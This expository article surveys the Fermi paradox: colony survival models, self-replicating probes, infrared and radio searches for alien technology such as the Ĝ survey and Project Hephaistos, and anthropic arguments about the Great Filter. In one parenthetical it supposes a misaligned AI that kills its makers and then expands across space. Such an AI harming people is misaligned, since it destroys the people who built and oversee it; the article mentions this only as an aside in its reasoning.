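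But the settlements behind the front can die. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues give each one a lifetime T<sub>s</sub> and an average time T<sub>l</sub> between launches to a new system. Deaths and new settlements eventually balance, and the fraction of suitable systems that have settlers is then

$$X = 1 - \frac{T_l}{T_s}$$

If settlements last a million years and need 900,000 years to find their next target, only 10% of suitable systems have settlers at any time. If settlements die out before their first launch, the galaxy empties. In one example, where 3% of systems are suitable and settlements last a million years, Earth would have about a 10% chance of going a million years without settlers in a galaxy full of them. In some simulations, clusters of systems kept resettling one another while large regions around them stayed empty, and in one of these runs that chance was about 89%.

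This undermines Hart's claim that if nobody is here, nobody exists, but the argument works only over short periods. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues chose a million years because their simulations ran no longer than that. If each million years is an independent trial, a 10% chance of no visit becomes 10<sup>-100</sup> over 100 million years. The team would answer that Earth may well have had settlers long ago, since a colony that lasted 10,000 years some 4 billion years ago would have left no trace in the rocks. Their model can therefore explain why nobody is here now, but it can't explain why nobody ever came unless settlers don't want the solar system or choose to leave it alone.

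The balance also depends on settlements eventually dying out and launches being rare. Machines that repair themselves could last much longer than a colony of living beings, and they don't need a habitable planet. In the formula, a longer T<sub>s</sub> and a shorter T<sub>l</sub> both move X closer to 1.

### Industry without its makers

Sending crews also takes a great deal of energy. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite an estimate that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 5% of light speed would need about six years of the total energy output of a civilization of 900 billion people spread across its solar system. That is roughly 150 billion times the energy of Ivliev's probe.

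Sending a probe is cheap only if the probe can build copies of itself without help. We can use known physics to calculate the energy needed, the travel times and the limits set by cosmic expansion, but we don't know how to build a reliable self-replicating factory. Nobody has yet made a machine that can turn raw rock into a complete copy of itself, including its computer chips. Living cells copy themselves from simple materials, so replication is possible, but that doesn't show we can engineer a machine to do it on an asteroid.

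NASA studied a self-replicating lunar factory around 1980. Ellery calls self-replicating probes imminent and, according to Ivliev, bases his case on progress in 3D printing, robotics and electronics production. Ivliev also cites SpaceX, which in June 2026 unveiled a satellite for computing in orbit, ahead of an application to launch up to a million of them. The company's long-range vision includes manufacturing on the Moon. These are company targets, and a factory that makes satellites is still far from being able to build other factories.

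Ivliev thinks partial replication would be enough, with each probe using spare parts from home to make two or three new ones. But if even one essential part can only come from home, each line of probes ends when its spares run out. To keep multiplying, the probes must be able to make every essential part somewhere along the way.

Some critics also expect copying errors to produce mutant probes that prey on the others and stop the expansion. Wiley replies that the predators would also have to stop and build copies, so they could never catch up with the probes on the far side of the expanding wave. He adds that filling the galaxy takes about 100 billion copies, whereas a human body goes through some 100,000 times as many cell divisions in a lifetime, often without cancer. This shows that very reliable copying is possible, but a probe might not achieve it. Armstrong and Sandberg's direct launches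 help more, because errors would have only two or three generations in which to build up.

Storing a probe's instructions is easy, since DNA holds almost 10<sup>21</sup> bits per gram, but carrying them out is much harder. A probe in another star system has to find ore, build factories, make repairs and handle surprises. A signal home and its reply would take years from the nearest star and millions of years from another galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg simply assume that any task that can be performed can be automated, and they include the AI in the replicator's 30 grams. A civilization must build AI that can run an entire industry without supervision before it can expand with such probes, so it would face any danger from building that AI before the expansion starts.

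## What telescopes have searched for and not found

The swarms of solar collectors in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan would give off a lot of heat, and if they surrounded most of a galaxy's stars, our infrared telescopes could detect it. Astronomers have looked for such heat in about 100,000 galaxies and around more than 100 million stars, but have confirmed no cases. These searches would all miss a civilization that uses as little energy as ours.

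### Kardashev's scale and waste heat

In 1964, the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev ranked civilizations by the energy they command. Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, describe his three types as follows:

| Type | Energy supply | Power for the Earth, the Sun or a large galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| I | All the starlight that reaches one planet | 1.7 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts |
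| II | The whole output of one star | 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts |
| III | Most of the output of a galaxy's stars | about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> watts |

The physicist Freeman Dyson had proposed in 1960 that a civilization in need of energy would surround its star with collectors, an arrangement now known as a Dyson sphere. He pointed out that we could look for its heat. Machines don't use energy up, so whatever a civilization absorbs has to leave again in some form. The Ĝ team (the name stands for "Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies") keeps track of this with four quantities, each a fraction of the available starlight:

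$$\alpha + \epsilon = \gamma + \nu$$

Here α is the starlight the civilization absorbs, ε is energy from other sources, γ is waste heat, and ν is energy that leaves in other ways, such as radio beams. Unless the civilization stores energy or deliberately beams it away, γ is about as large as α.

The temperature of the waste heat depends on the size of the shell. A shell of radius R that absorbs a star's whole output L must radiate the same amount from its outer surface:

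$$L = 4\pi R^2 \sigma T^4 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \left(\frac{L}{4\pi R^2 \sigma}\right)^{1/4}$$

where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, 5.67 × 10<sup>-8</sup> watts per square meter per K<sup>4</sup>. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, L/4πR² is 1,361 watts per square meter, so T is 394 kelvin, or about 120 °C. By Wien's law, a body at that temperature glows most strongly at a wavelength of 2,898 ÷ 394 = 7.4 micrometers. The Sun itself is brightest near 0.5 micrometers. A shell four times as far out would be half as hot and would glow most strongly at twice the wavelength.

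Even a partial shell of collectors around a star would stand out in the mid-infrared, where ordinary stars emit little light. If collectors at 300 kelvin absorbed a tenth of a Sun-like star's light, the star would look 10% dimmer to the eye but about 60 times brighter at 12 micrometers.

### A hundred thousand galaxies

Griffith and colleagues began with Hart's argument, which implies that nearly every galaxy should be either full of settlers or empty. They add that our solar panels fall short of enclosing the Sun by a factor of about 10<sup>17</sup>, while our farthest probes fall short of the nearest star by a factor of only a few thousand. A civilization that could enclose its own star could therefore probably travel to others already, and we should look for whole galaxies of enclosed stars. (Distance is a crude measure of difficulty, since a dead probe that drifts past another star hasn't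 settled anything.)

Griffith and colleagues took their data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in 2010 at four infrared wavelengths between 3.4 and 22 micrometers. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. I* (2014), WISE had 5 times the resolution and 1,000 times the sensitivity of its predecessor, IRAS. The team selected 202,851 sources that looked larger than a point and lay away from the plane of the Milky Way. After removing instrument errors, foreground nebulae and stars, they inspected the remaining 75,846 sources by eye and kept 30,808.

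For each source, the researchers calculated the largest share of starlight that a civilization could be turning into heat. They assumed each galaxy contained no dust, so that all of its excess infrared light counted as possible waste heat. The highest value was 85%, for NGC 4355, where a well-studied active nucleus (a black hole that is swallowing gas) heats the surrounding dust. Only 50 galaxies had a maximum above 50%, including Arp 220, where colliding galaxies have set off a burst of star formation. The full catalog lists 563 sources with a maximum of 25% or more, some of them nebulae in our own galaxy.

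The survey therefore rules out a civilization that turns more than 85% of the starlight into heat in any of the 100,000 galaxies, and one that turns more than 50% into heat in all but 50 of them. Natural dust probably explains those 50 as well, but a civilization that used a fifth of the starlight in an ordinary dusty spiral could have escaped notice. Dust-free elliptical galaxies would allow a much stricter test, because waste heat equal to only a few percent of the starlight would show. Griffith and colleagues didn't run this test because the color cut that removed stars from their sample also removed many ellipticals.

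These limits apply to the galaxies as they were when their light left. That was some 50 million years ago for NGC 4355, in the Virgo Cluster, and about half a billion years ago for another unusually red galaxy, at a redshift of 0.039. These delays are modest if Lineweaver is right that most Earth-like planets are older than ours, because most civilizations could then have arisen much earlier.

Other searches have looked for missing starlight. In 1999, James Annis used the Tully–Fisher relation, which predicts a spiral galaxy's brightness from its rotation speed. A galaxy whose inhabitants had covered most of its stars would be too dim for its rotation speed, whatever the temperature of the waste heat. His sample was about a thousandth the size of the Ĝ survey's. Griffith and colleagues also checked a set of galaxies that have hydrogen gas but no visible stars, in case something was hiding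 the stars, and found no infrared glow. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, cite nine papers on galaxy-scale searches between 1999 and 2021 and report that none produced a strong candidate.

*The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) infers that physics offers no easy, abundant source of energy other than starlight. If it did, advanced civilizations could outshine their own galaxies, and waste heat on that scale is very rare in the nearby universe. The inference holds only if there are civilizations to use such a source.

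### Five million nearby stars

Searches for Dyson spheres around individual stars began with data from the infrared satellite IRAS. Jun Jugaku and Shiro Nishimura examined 545 stars within 82 light-years and found no nearly complete sphere. Richard Carrigan examined 11,000 infrared sources and found a few weak candidates, most of which were probably dusty stars.

Project Hephaistos, based at Uppsala University, combines data from WISE and Gaia, a European satellite that measures the distances of stars. Its first paper, in 2022, covered more than 100 million stars up to about 16,000 light-years away. In the most favorable case, it found that at most about one star in 100,000 could have a Dyson sphere. The limit is much weaker for spheres that catch only a small part of their star's light, because dust produces the same signal.

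The second paper looked for individual candidates. Suazo and colleagues took 265 ordinary stars and calculated how each would look with a shell of between 100 and 700 kelvin that caught at least 10% of its light. This gave them 220,745 models to compare with real stars:

| Filter | Stars left |
|---|---|
| Within 300 parsecs (about 980 light-years) | about 5 million |
| Visible to WISE at both 12 and 22 micrometers | about 320,000 |
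| Brightness close to that of a model with a Dyson sphere | 11,243 |
| No nebula around the star, according to an image classifier | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability or an unreliable distance | 5,137 |
| Clear signal at both wavelengths | 368 |
| No problem visible in the images | 7 |

The seven that remained, labelled A to G, are all M dwarfs, which are small, cool, red stars. They are about 470 to 900 light-years away, and the excess heat equals 3% to 16% of each star's light. Debris from colliding planets can produce that much, but astronomers have seen such debris only around M dwarfs that show signs of youth, and these seven show none.

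Even if all seven candidates turn out to have natural explanations, we can't conclude that fewer than one nearby star in 5 million has a Dyson sphere, because the filters would also have rejected real ones. They reject any star that flickers, as a star would if large panels passed in front of it, and they removed 328 of the last 368 stars because another object overlapped them in the images.

### Where the candidates' heat comes from

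WISE images are blurry. They spread a point of light over about 6.5 arcseconds at a wavelength of 12 micrometers and 12 arcseconds at 22 micrometers (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). If a distant galaxy full of warm dust lies almost directly behind a star, WISE records the two as one object that gives off more heat than a star should.

In *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidate G*, Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2025) used networks of radio telescopes to show that the radio source near candidate G is an active galactic nucleus more than 5 arcseconds from the star, and that the excess heat attributed to the star comes from the same place as the radio source. The source is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, a rare type in which thick dust absorbs the light of an active nucleus and re-emits it as infrared.

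Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, explained two more candidates, D and E, using James Webb Space Telescope observations from the summer of 2025. The images show a second object about 1 arcsecond from each star. A shell of the right temperature around either star would be less than 0.01 arcseconds across, too small for the telescope to separate from the star. Star D provides about 80% of the combined light at 5.6 micrometers but only about 2% at 15 micrometers. Redshifted lines in the spectra show that both second objects are at cosmological distances, and the stars show no sign of extra heat.

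Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, checked the others, along with three newer candidates, by measuring whether the heat is centered on the star and by looking for faint galaxies in older images. As of July 2026, the ten stood as follows:

| Candidates | Evidence that the heat comes from a background galaxy |
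|---|---|
| D, E | Direct, from Webb images and spectra |
| G | Direct, from radio images |
| B, C | Strong: the heat is centered about 3 arcseconds from the star, where there is a radio source (B) or a faint galaxy (C) |
| A | Suggestive: a radio source lies almost exactly behind the star; Webb results still to come |
| F, H, J | Ambiguous |
| I | Weak |

The archival method found nothing unusual about star D, even though a galaxy lies 1 arcsecond away from it. A similar result for star I is therefore poor evidence that the heat comes from the star itself.

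Suazo and colleagues had thought that background galaxies would affect only a minority of the candidates. They estimated that about one star in 83,000 has a suitable galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds. They applied this rate only to stars that WISE had detected at the longer wavelengths, which implies two or three chance alignments. Zackrisson and colleagues explain that this was a mistake, since some of those stars were in the sample only because a galaxy behind them had supplied the light that WISE detected. Applying the rate to all 5 million stars gives about 60 alignments. Other filters would catch most of these, but the estimate shows that seven alignments would not be surprising.

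There may not be enough hot dust-obscured galaxies to account for every candidate. Surveys have found about 0.03 per square degree, and explaining all the candidates would require at least 0.5. However, most of the candidates are fainter than the galaxies in those surveys, and fainter galaxies are much more numerous. The galaxy behind E also looks more like an ordinary starburst galaxy, so other kinds of dusty galaxy can produce the same false signal.

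### Small users and cold shells

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A Type I civilization, which uses all the light that reaches its planet, would have to increase its energy use about 200 million times to use 10% of its star's light, the level Suazo and colleagues looked for. Civilizations may have no reason to grow that much.

Civilizations that do build shells might make them too cold for WISE to detect. The Hephaistos models stop at 100 kelvin, which for the Sun means a shell between the orbits of Saturn and Uranus. A colder shell could be useful for computing, because the minimum energy needed to erase a bit is proportional to temperature. A computer at 50 kelvin could in principle erase about eight times as many bits per joule as one at 394 kelvin, the temperature of a shell at the Earth's distance from the Sun. But the 50-kelvin shell would have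 to be 62 times as far out, with almost 3,900 times the area. Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm uses half of Mercury, which would provide only 0.15 grams per square meter at that distance. Kitchen foil weighs over 200 times as much. A civilization could still build a shell this cold, but it would need much more material or extremely thin collectors.

### Radio signals

Wright, Kanodia and Lubar (2018) argue in *How Much SETI Has Been Done?* that the search for radio signals has hardly started, whereas many versions of the Fermi paradox assume that we have listened carefully and heard nothing. A signal could come from any direction, at any frequency, time or strength, and they treat eight such variables as the dimensions of a search space. They calculate that several large radio programs had covered a few parts in 10<sup>18</sup> of this space, about the ratio of a large hot tub or small swimming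 pool to the Earth's oceans.

*The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) describes an earlier estimate by the astronomer Jill Tarter and colleagues, which ranges from 5 × 10<sup>-26</sup> for transmitters that last 100 years to 1.5 × 10<sup>-18</sup> for those that last 3 billion years. The estimate assumes 100 billion stars, 9 billion frequency channels between 1 and 10 gigahertz, and a transmitter as powerful as the one at the Arecibo observatory.

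These fractions don't give the probability that we have missed a signal. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) objects that they count every part of the search space equally, although much of it may have almost no chance of containing a signal, and that they give high frequencies too much weight. Still, the searches rule out only sufficiently strong transmitters that were sending toward us from the surveyed stars, on the recorded frequencies, while a telescope was pointed at them.

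### Artifacts in the solar system

A telescope shows each star at a single moment in its history, whereas a probe that reached the solar system long ago might still be here. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026) gives this as the main reason to search nearby, because the solar system could preserve evidence of visits from any time in its 4.5 billion years. Few such searches have been done, and *The Nine Axes of Merit for Technosignature Searches* (2019) calls their completeness "extremely low", even though existing instruments could do many of them. *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System* (2025) proposes looking for glints of sunlight from flat, shiny surfaces beyond the orbits of most satellites. It warns that some probes could have disintegrated after hundreds of thousands of years.

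We can't rule out a dead probe on one of the vast number of asteroids, or even a working one the size of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator. Such a replicator is supposed to go on to turn planets into solar collectors, but Mercury is intact and no collectors surround the Sun. If self-replicating probes ever arrived, they didn't take that step.

### Galaxies compared with single stars

| Search | What it excludes | Distance (light-years) | Age of the light |
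|---|---|---|---|
| Griffith and colleagues, 100,000 galaxies | Waste heat above 85% of starlight | tens to hundreds of millions, for typical nearby galaxies | the same number of years |
| Jugaku and Nishimura, 545 stars | Nearly complete shells | up to 82 | up to 82 years |
| Hephaistos 2022, over 100 million stars | Shells around more than 1 star in 100,000, at best | up to 16,000 | up to 16,000 years |
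| Hephaistos 2024, 5 million stars | No firm limit; looked for shells that catch 10% or more | up to 980 | up to 980 years |
| Radio searches | Strong signals in a few parts in 10<sup>18</sup> of the search space, or less | varies | varies |
| Solar system | Large-scale use of planets or sunlight | within the solar system | up to 4.5 billion years of history |

The galaxy survey is the best evidence against civilizations that take over whole galaxies. If a fraction p of galaxies contained a civilization that used nearly all its galaxy's starlight, the chance of finding none among 100,000 galaxies would be e<sup>-100,000p</sup>, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1 in 33,000. At 100 billion stars per galaxy, this limit means fewer than one such civilization for every 3 × 10<sup>15</sup> stars.

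The survey covered roughly 10<sup>16</sup> stars, or one in 100,000 of the 10<sup>21</sup> in Hanson's argument for the Great Filter. For the rest, his argument relies on the fact that we haven't noticed anything odd in galaxies that nobody has checked this way, or that nobody from them has reached us.

Within the Milky Way we can set a tighter limit on energy use, because we can examine stars one at a time. No civilization has enclosed a large share of the galaxy's stars. But even if the best Hephaistos limit of 1 in 100,000 held across the whole galaxy, up to a million stars could have Dyson spheres. If each belonged to a civilization that never left its own star, the filter would lie between enclosing a star and settling others.

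None of the infrared searches would detect a galaxy with a settlement at every star if each settlement used only as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, because their combined waste heat would be less than a billionth of the galaxy's starlight. The main evidence against such settlers in the Milky Way is still Hart's observation that none of them are here.

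## How counting observers moves the Great Filter

An empty sky fits an early filter and a late one equally well, but our existence might help to tell them apart. If the filter is late, far more civilizations reach our stage, so we may have been more likely to be among them. Whitmire made a similar argument about the origin of life, and critics objected that somebody would exist somewhere in any case. Philosophers have proposed two main rules for weighing such evidence, which can give very different answers.

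### Two rules, two worlds

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the actual observers in a chosen class, called the reference class. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you give a hypothesis more weight in proportion to how many observers in your situation would exist if it were true.

Two hypothetical worlds have a billion habitable planets each. In world E, which has an early filter, one planet in a million reaches our stage, and all of those civilizations survive and expand. In world L, which has a late filter, every planet reaches our stage, and one civilization in a million survives to expand. Each world has 1,000 expanding civilizations, so both look equally empty. But E has 1,000 civilizations that reach our stage, while L has a billion. Someone who initially thinks E and L are equally likely and accepts SIA should therefore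 favor L by a million to one.

With SSA, only the share of the class that is in our situation matters. Suppose that an expanding civilization eventually has a billion times as many people as one at our stage, and that every planet in both worlds has had as many animals as a civilization at our stage has people:

| Who is in the class | Share at our stage in E | Share at our stage in L | Odds for L |
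|---|---|---|---|
| Only people at our stage | all | all | 1 to 1 |
| Those and people in expanding civilizations | 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,001 | about 1 million to 1 |
| People at our stage and animals | 1 in a million | 1 in 2 | about 500,000 to 1 |

The last row assumes that E's improbable step came after animals evolved. If that step was the origin of life, the planets that failed to take it have no animals, and the odds are 1 to 1 again. SSA provides no way to choose the reference class.

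### Grace's argument

Katja Grace's *SIA doomsday* (2010) applied SIA to the Great Filter. The empty sky sets a minimum size for the whole filter. SIA favors worlds where many civilizations reach our stage. In those worlds the steps behind us were easy, so more of the filter has to lie ahead. In *Beware future filters*, Hanson endorsed her insight and showed that even a small share of the filter would put us in danger. If the total filter is one in 10<sup>21</sup> and a tenth of it, measured in powers of ten, lies ahead, our chance of ever starting a visible expansion is one in 10<sup>2.1</sup>, or less than 1%.

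SIA was better known for countering another gloomy argument, the Doomsday Argument, which applies SSA to all humans who will ever live. It concludes that there will probably not be many more humans, because if there were, we would be unusually early in the order of births. SIA cancels this inference because a long future and a short one contain the same number of people in our position. Grace explains in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* that the cancellation fails for the filter because we don't know how many other civilizations are at our stage. SIA favors a late filter because there would then be more of them.

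Grace later claimed, in *Anthropic principles agree on bigger future*, that SSA and SIA both make a strong late filter more likely than we would otherwise think, and that we can accept this without settling the dispute between them. The first row of the table is an exception. Grace acknowledges in her thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), that SSA gives different results with some parameters.

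Stuart Armstrong at first accepted the argument, but later described a gap in it in *SIA won't doom you*. We know roughly how old the galaxy is, so SIA should count only civilizations that reach our stage at about the same time as us. Counting this way also favors worlds with no filter, where life started late everywhere and the galaxy is now full of civilizations like ours that haven't had time to expand. SIA favors such a world as much as an equally crowded one with a late filter, so which is more likely depends on how plausible each was before applying SIA. The late start requires the kind of coincidence in timing that Hart found hard to believe. Armstrong still thinks SIA makes a late filter more likely overall, but he says nobody has proved it.

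### Civilizations we should be able to see

Olson (2020) used SIA in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* to predict what a search of distant galaxies would find. In his model, expanding civilizations appear at random places, and the rate at which they appear depends on how many Earth-like planets formed several billion years earlier, which leaves time for evolution. They all spread between galaxies at the same constant speed v, a fraction of the speed of light, and visibly change the regions they occupy.

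Let α be the rate at which they appear. Olson gives every power of ten the same weight, so the prior is proportional to 1/α. SIA multiplies this by α, because a universe with more expanding civilizations also has more at our stage. It also multiplies by the share of space that nobody has taken yet, since we appeared in an empty galaxy. That share is e<sup>-x</sup>, where x is the average number of civilizations that would have reached any given place by now. The result is

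$$\frac{1}{\alpha} \times \alpha \times e^{-x} = e^{-x}$$

Since x is proportional to α, this is an exponential distribution for x, with a mean of 1. In other words, SIA pushes the number of expanding civilizations up until, on average, one would have reached us by now. Light travels 1/v times as fast as they do, so it could have reached us from 1/v³ times as many civilizations. Subtracting those that would already be here gives the expected number that we could see:

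$$\frac{1}{v^3} - 1$$

The probability of seeing at least one is 1 − v³.

| Expansion speed (share of light speed) | Expected number visible | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 999 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 7 | 87.5% |
| 80% | 0.95 | 49% |
| 90% | 0.37 | 27% |

The survey by Griffith and colleagues covered only fairly nearby galaxies, but these civilizations could be billions of light-years away, so it hardly tests the prediction.

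### What a search could tell us about survival

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, asked what the same model implies for humanity. They split the rate of expanding civilizations into the rate at which civilizations reach our stage and the fraction q of those that go on to expand. Our empty surroundings limit only the number that expand. If q is half as large, twice as many civilizations can reach our stage within that limit, and SIA doubles the weight. Slower expansion also leaves more room for civilizations like ours, so altogether

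$$\text{new weight} \propto \frac{\text{old weight}}{q \, v^3}$$

Someone who thinks maximum expansion speeds of 10% and 90% of light speed are equally likely would, after counting observers, favor the lower speed by 9³ = 729 to 1, which is 99.9% confidence. Similarly, someone who thinks the chance that a civilization like ours ever expands is equally likely to be 50% or 1% would become 98% confident that it is 1%.

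If a perfect search of our past light cone found no expanding civilizations, it would completely cancel the shift toward low speeds, because slow civilizations should be numerous and visible. If a search with only a 1% chance of noticing each civilization also found none, it would cut the odds from 729:1 to about 67:1.

But no search result changes the estimate of q. A search can show only how many civilizations expanded, and that number is the same whether many reached our stage and few survived or few reached it and all survived. Our estimate of q would return to its original value only if we began to expand ourselves, and by then we would already have survived the danger.

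A low q might only mean that most civilizations choose to stay at home. Olson and Ord reply that if q is the product of several independent chances, one for each danger or decision that every civilization faces, then SIA makes us more pessimistic about all of them. The size of each shift depends on the prior, though. Someone who is certain that at least half of all civilizations survive nuclear weapons can at most double the odds of the lower survival rates. SIA therefore puts most of the blame on whatever we can't rule out as nearly universal, which could be an unknown technology or a widespread preference for staying at home. (A misaligned AI that expanded after killing its makers would not lower q.)

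Olson and Ord suggest testing SIA by seeing whether fast spacecraft turn out to be practical. If so, SIA's prediction of low speeds fails, and its pessimism about survival becomes less credible. They mention Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny craft to the stars at 20% of light speed. Its success would be weak evidence, because a probe that flies past a nearby star doesn't have to stop, copy itself or survive a trip between galaxies.

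### How many neighbors SIA implies

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden, 2019) started from the ranges in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*. Finnveden lowered the median for the origin of life from once per planet to once per 10<sup>100</sup> planets, so that if he concluded that civilizations are common, it would be despite the prior. He let the fraction of civilizations that settle other galaxies vary between 1 in 10,000 and 1, and assumed that their probes fly at 80% of light speed.

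On these assumptions, civilizations from about 1.74 × 10<sup>16</sup> Earth-like planets could have reached us by now. If each planet has a chance f of producing one that spreads between galaxies, the probability that none has arrived is

$$(1 - f)^{1.74 \times 10^{16}}$$

This practically rules out values of f above 10<sup>-15</sup> but hardly affects those below 10<sup>-20</sup>. Without SIA, we would therefore probably be alone. With SIA, the median for f is 3.9 × 10<sup>-17</sup>, or one planet in 26 quadrillion. Multiplying the median by the number of planets gives 0.68 expected arrivals. Olson's much simpler model has a median of 0.69.

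Finnveden then simulated how civilizations spread. If we set out now, others would already hold 95% of the space we could reach, on average. If we stayed home, they would later take about 64% of the remaining 5%, and the rest would stay empty. The 64% figure ranged from roughly 50% to 80% under other assumptions about planets and speeds.

SIA makes the late filter about as strong as the prior permits, but the part of the filter it leaves in our past is still large. Even if only one civilization in 10,000 expands, the lowest fraction Finnveden allows, an f of 3.9 × 10<sup>-17</sup> means that about one planet in 2.6 trillion reaches our stage. Finnveden excluded stronger late filters because they would leave us little chance of affecting the long-term future, so we can't use his results to estimate how likely they are.

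The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* found a similar disagreement between SIA and SSA. Under SIA, many expanding civilizations will almost certainly appear in the region we could ever affect. Under SSA, there is about an 85% chance that none will, but this figure depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars are habitable, because SSA treats the time at which we appeared as typical.

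### Betting against the evidence

The main complaint about SIA is that it favors crowded universes without limit. If E's early filter were one in a trillion instead of one in a million, SIA would favor L by a trillion to one before anyone had examined a planet. A thousand-to-one result from biology in favor of E would only reduce that to a billion to one. Philosophers call someone who reasons this way the presumptuous philosopher.

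*Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* gives the example of life traveling between stars. A universe where this is possible might have a billion times as many civilizations, so SIA gives us strong grounds to believe that it is possible, whatever the chemistry turns out to be.

Olson replies that SIA favors observers with our evidence, and too many expanding civilizations would leave no empty galaxies for us to appear in. This limits how many civilizations expand but not how many fail, so it does not counter Grace's conclusion. He calls SIA the weakest link in his argument. Even if the prior for α spans 10<sup>122</sup> orders of magnitude, as Lacki's scale would allow, SIA narrows it to about three, which Olson acknowledges is a reason for suspicion.

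Ćirković reviews the arguments for SIA in *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* and finds them flawed or inconclusive. Brewer and colleagues examine a close relative of SIA that favors theories in which someone with exactly our memories is likely to exist. They add a step that treats that person as a random draw from all observers, which removes the bias toward large populations.

The argument also has a problem if the universe is infinite, because E and L would then both contain infinitely many civilizations at our stage, and SIA as usually stated would not favor either. Olson and Ord avoid this by counting observers per unit of volume, which is a further assumption.

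*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* uses SIA against Grace's conclusion. One expanding civilization with enough computing power could simulate far more people with our experiences than ever lived on real planets. If such simulations are possible, SIA favors worlds where civilizations survive to run them, and our apparently empty sky might be part of the simulation. In a comment on *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, its author reports that SIA no longer implies doom once he includes simulations.

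### Asking which policy is best

Armstrong tried to avoid the dispute in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2011). He asks which decision is best, rather than which world we are probably in, given that everyone who reasons as we do will make the same decision. The answer depends on what we value. If we want the largest total benefit, a choice that helps each civilization at our stage equally does a million times as much good in L as in E, because a million times as many civilizations make that choice. We should then act as if we accepted SIA, even if we think L is no more likely than E.

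This advantage disappears for decisions about the distant future. Suppose we could slightly improve the future of every civilization that survives. A thousand civilizations survive in each world, so the total benefit is the same. Someone who accepts SIA gets the same answer, because L is a million times more likely but our chance of surviving in it is a million times smaller. As Finnveden points out, we should then plan according to how likely each world seemed before we counted observers.

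The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two example worlds. In one that SIA makes very likely, about 2.5% of civilizations at our stage go on to expand. The figure is about 90% in the other, which matters greatly to someone who wants the most good in total and thinks our influence grows with the resources we control.

### Conclusions that hold under every rule

We see no sign of expanding civilizations, which limits how common they can be whichever way we count observers. On Finnveden's assumptions, fewer than about one Earth-like planet in 10<sup>15</sup> produces a civilization that spreads between galaxies.

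In the example, SIA favors L by a million to one, while SSA either favors L or leaves the odds unchanged, depending on the class. If we aren't sure which rule is right, we should raise our estimate of a late filter, but perhaps not by much. Suppose someone gives a late filter a 10% chance, has 10% confidence in SIA, and otherwise uses SSA with only people at our stage in the class. Averaging the two answers gives 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 10% = 19%. With no confidence in SIA, they would stay at 10% and have to rely on evidence about the steps themselves.

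## Our early date and the grabby aliens model

The universe is 13.8 billion years old, but according to Grabby Aliens, the website of Robin Hanson and three co-authors, the average star will last more than five trillion years. If planets around such long-lived stars can produce civilizations, nearly all civilizations should appear long after ours. Hanson and colleagues propose that we are early because expanding civilizations will soon fill the universe and leave no room for later ones. If they are right, our early date is evidence that aliens exist, even though we can't see any.

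### Why we seem early

The chance that a planet completes n hard steps in time rises with the nth power of its habitable lifetime. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. About 95% of stars will outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. Only about 8% of the gas between the stars has turned into stars so far.

Hanson and colleagues combine these facts in a formula for the rate at which advanced life appears at a date t after the Big Bang:

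$$\alpha(t) \propto \int_0^{\min(t,\,\bar{L})} \tau^{\,n-1}\; S(t-\tau)\; P(\tau)\; d\tau$$

Here τ is a planet's age, so its star formed at time t − τ. The first factor is the hard-steps law, written as a rate. The second, S, is the rate at which suitable stars formed, which they assume peaks 12 billion years after the Big Bang because exploding stars made early galaxies dangerous. The third, P(τ), is the share of planets still habitable at age τ, if none stays habitable longer than L̄.

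| Hard steps | Longest habitable lifetime | Share of advanced life that appears before today |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 billion years | under 10.6% |
| 3 | 15 billion years | under 10% |
| 2 | 20 billion years | under 8.4% |
| Any number they tried | over 1 trillion years | under 1% |

(The last two rows assume that small stars are as likely as large ones to have habitable planets.)

The paper's abstract puts the share that appears before today below 1%, except where there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for as long as 50 billion years. That overstates the result, because a short enough limit on planet lifetimes raises the share above 1% even with three or more hard steps. With six hard steps and a limit of 10 billion years, the formula implies that about 9% of advanced life appears before today, and a one-in-eleven coincidence hardly needs explaining. Our early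 date is only very surprising if some planets stay habitable much longer than the Earth will.

The Sun formed 9.2 billion years after the Big Bang, and planets around older stars have had more time to complete their hard steps. If some planets last more than about 20 billion years and there are more than about four hard steps, fewer than 10% of the civilizations that have appeared by now should have arisen around a star as young as ours. Hanson and colleagues take this as a reason to think that either there were few hard steps or life began near an older star and travelled here.

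### A deadline

The formula treats each planet as unaffected by events elsewhere, an assumption that Hanson and colleagues drop. If expanding civilizations take over most of space within the next few billion years, a planet that could have produced its own civilization in a trillion years will never do so, which makes our early date less surprising.

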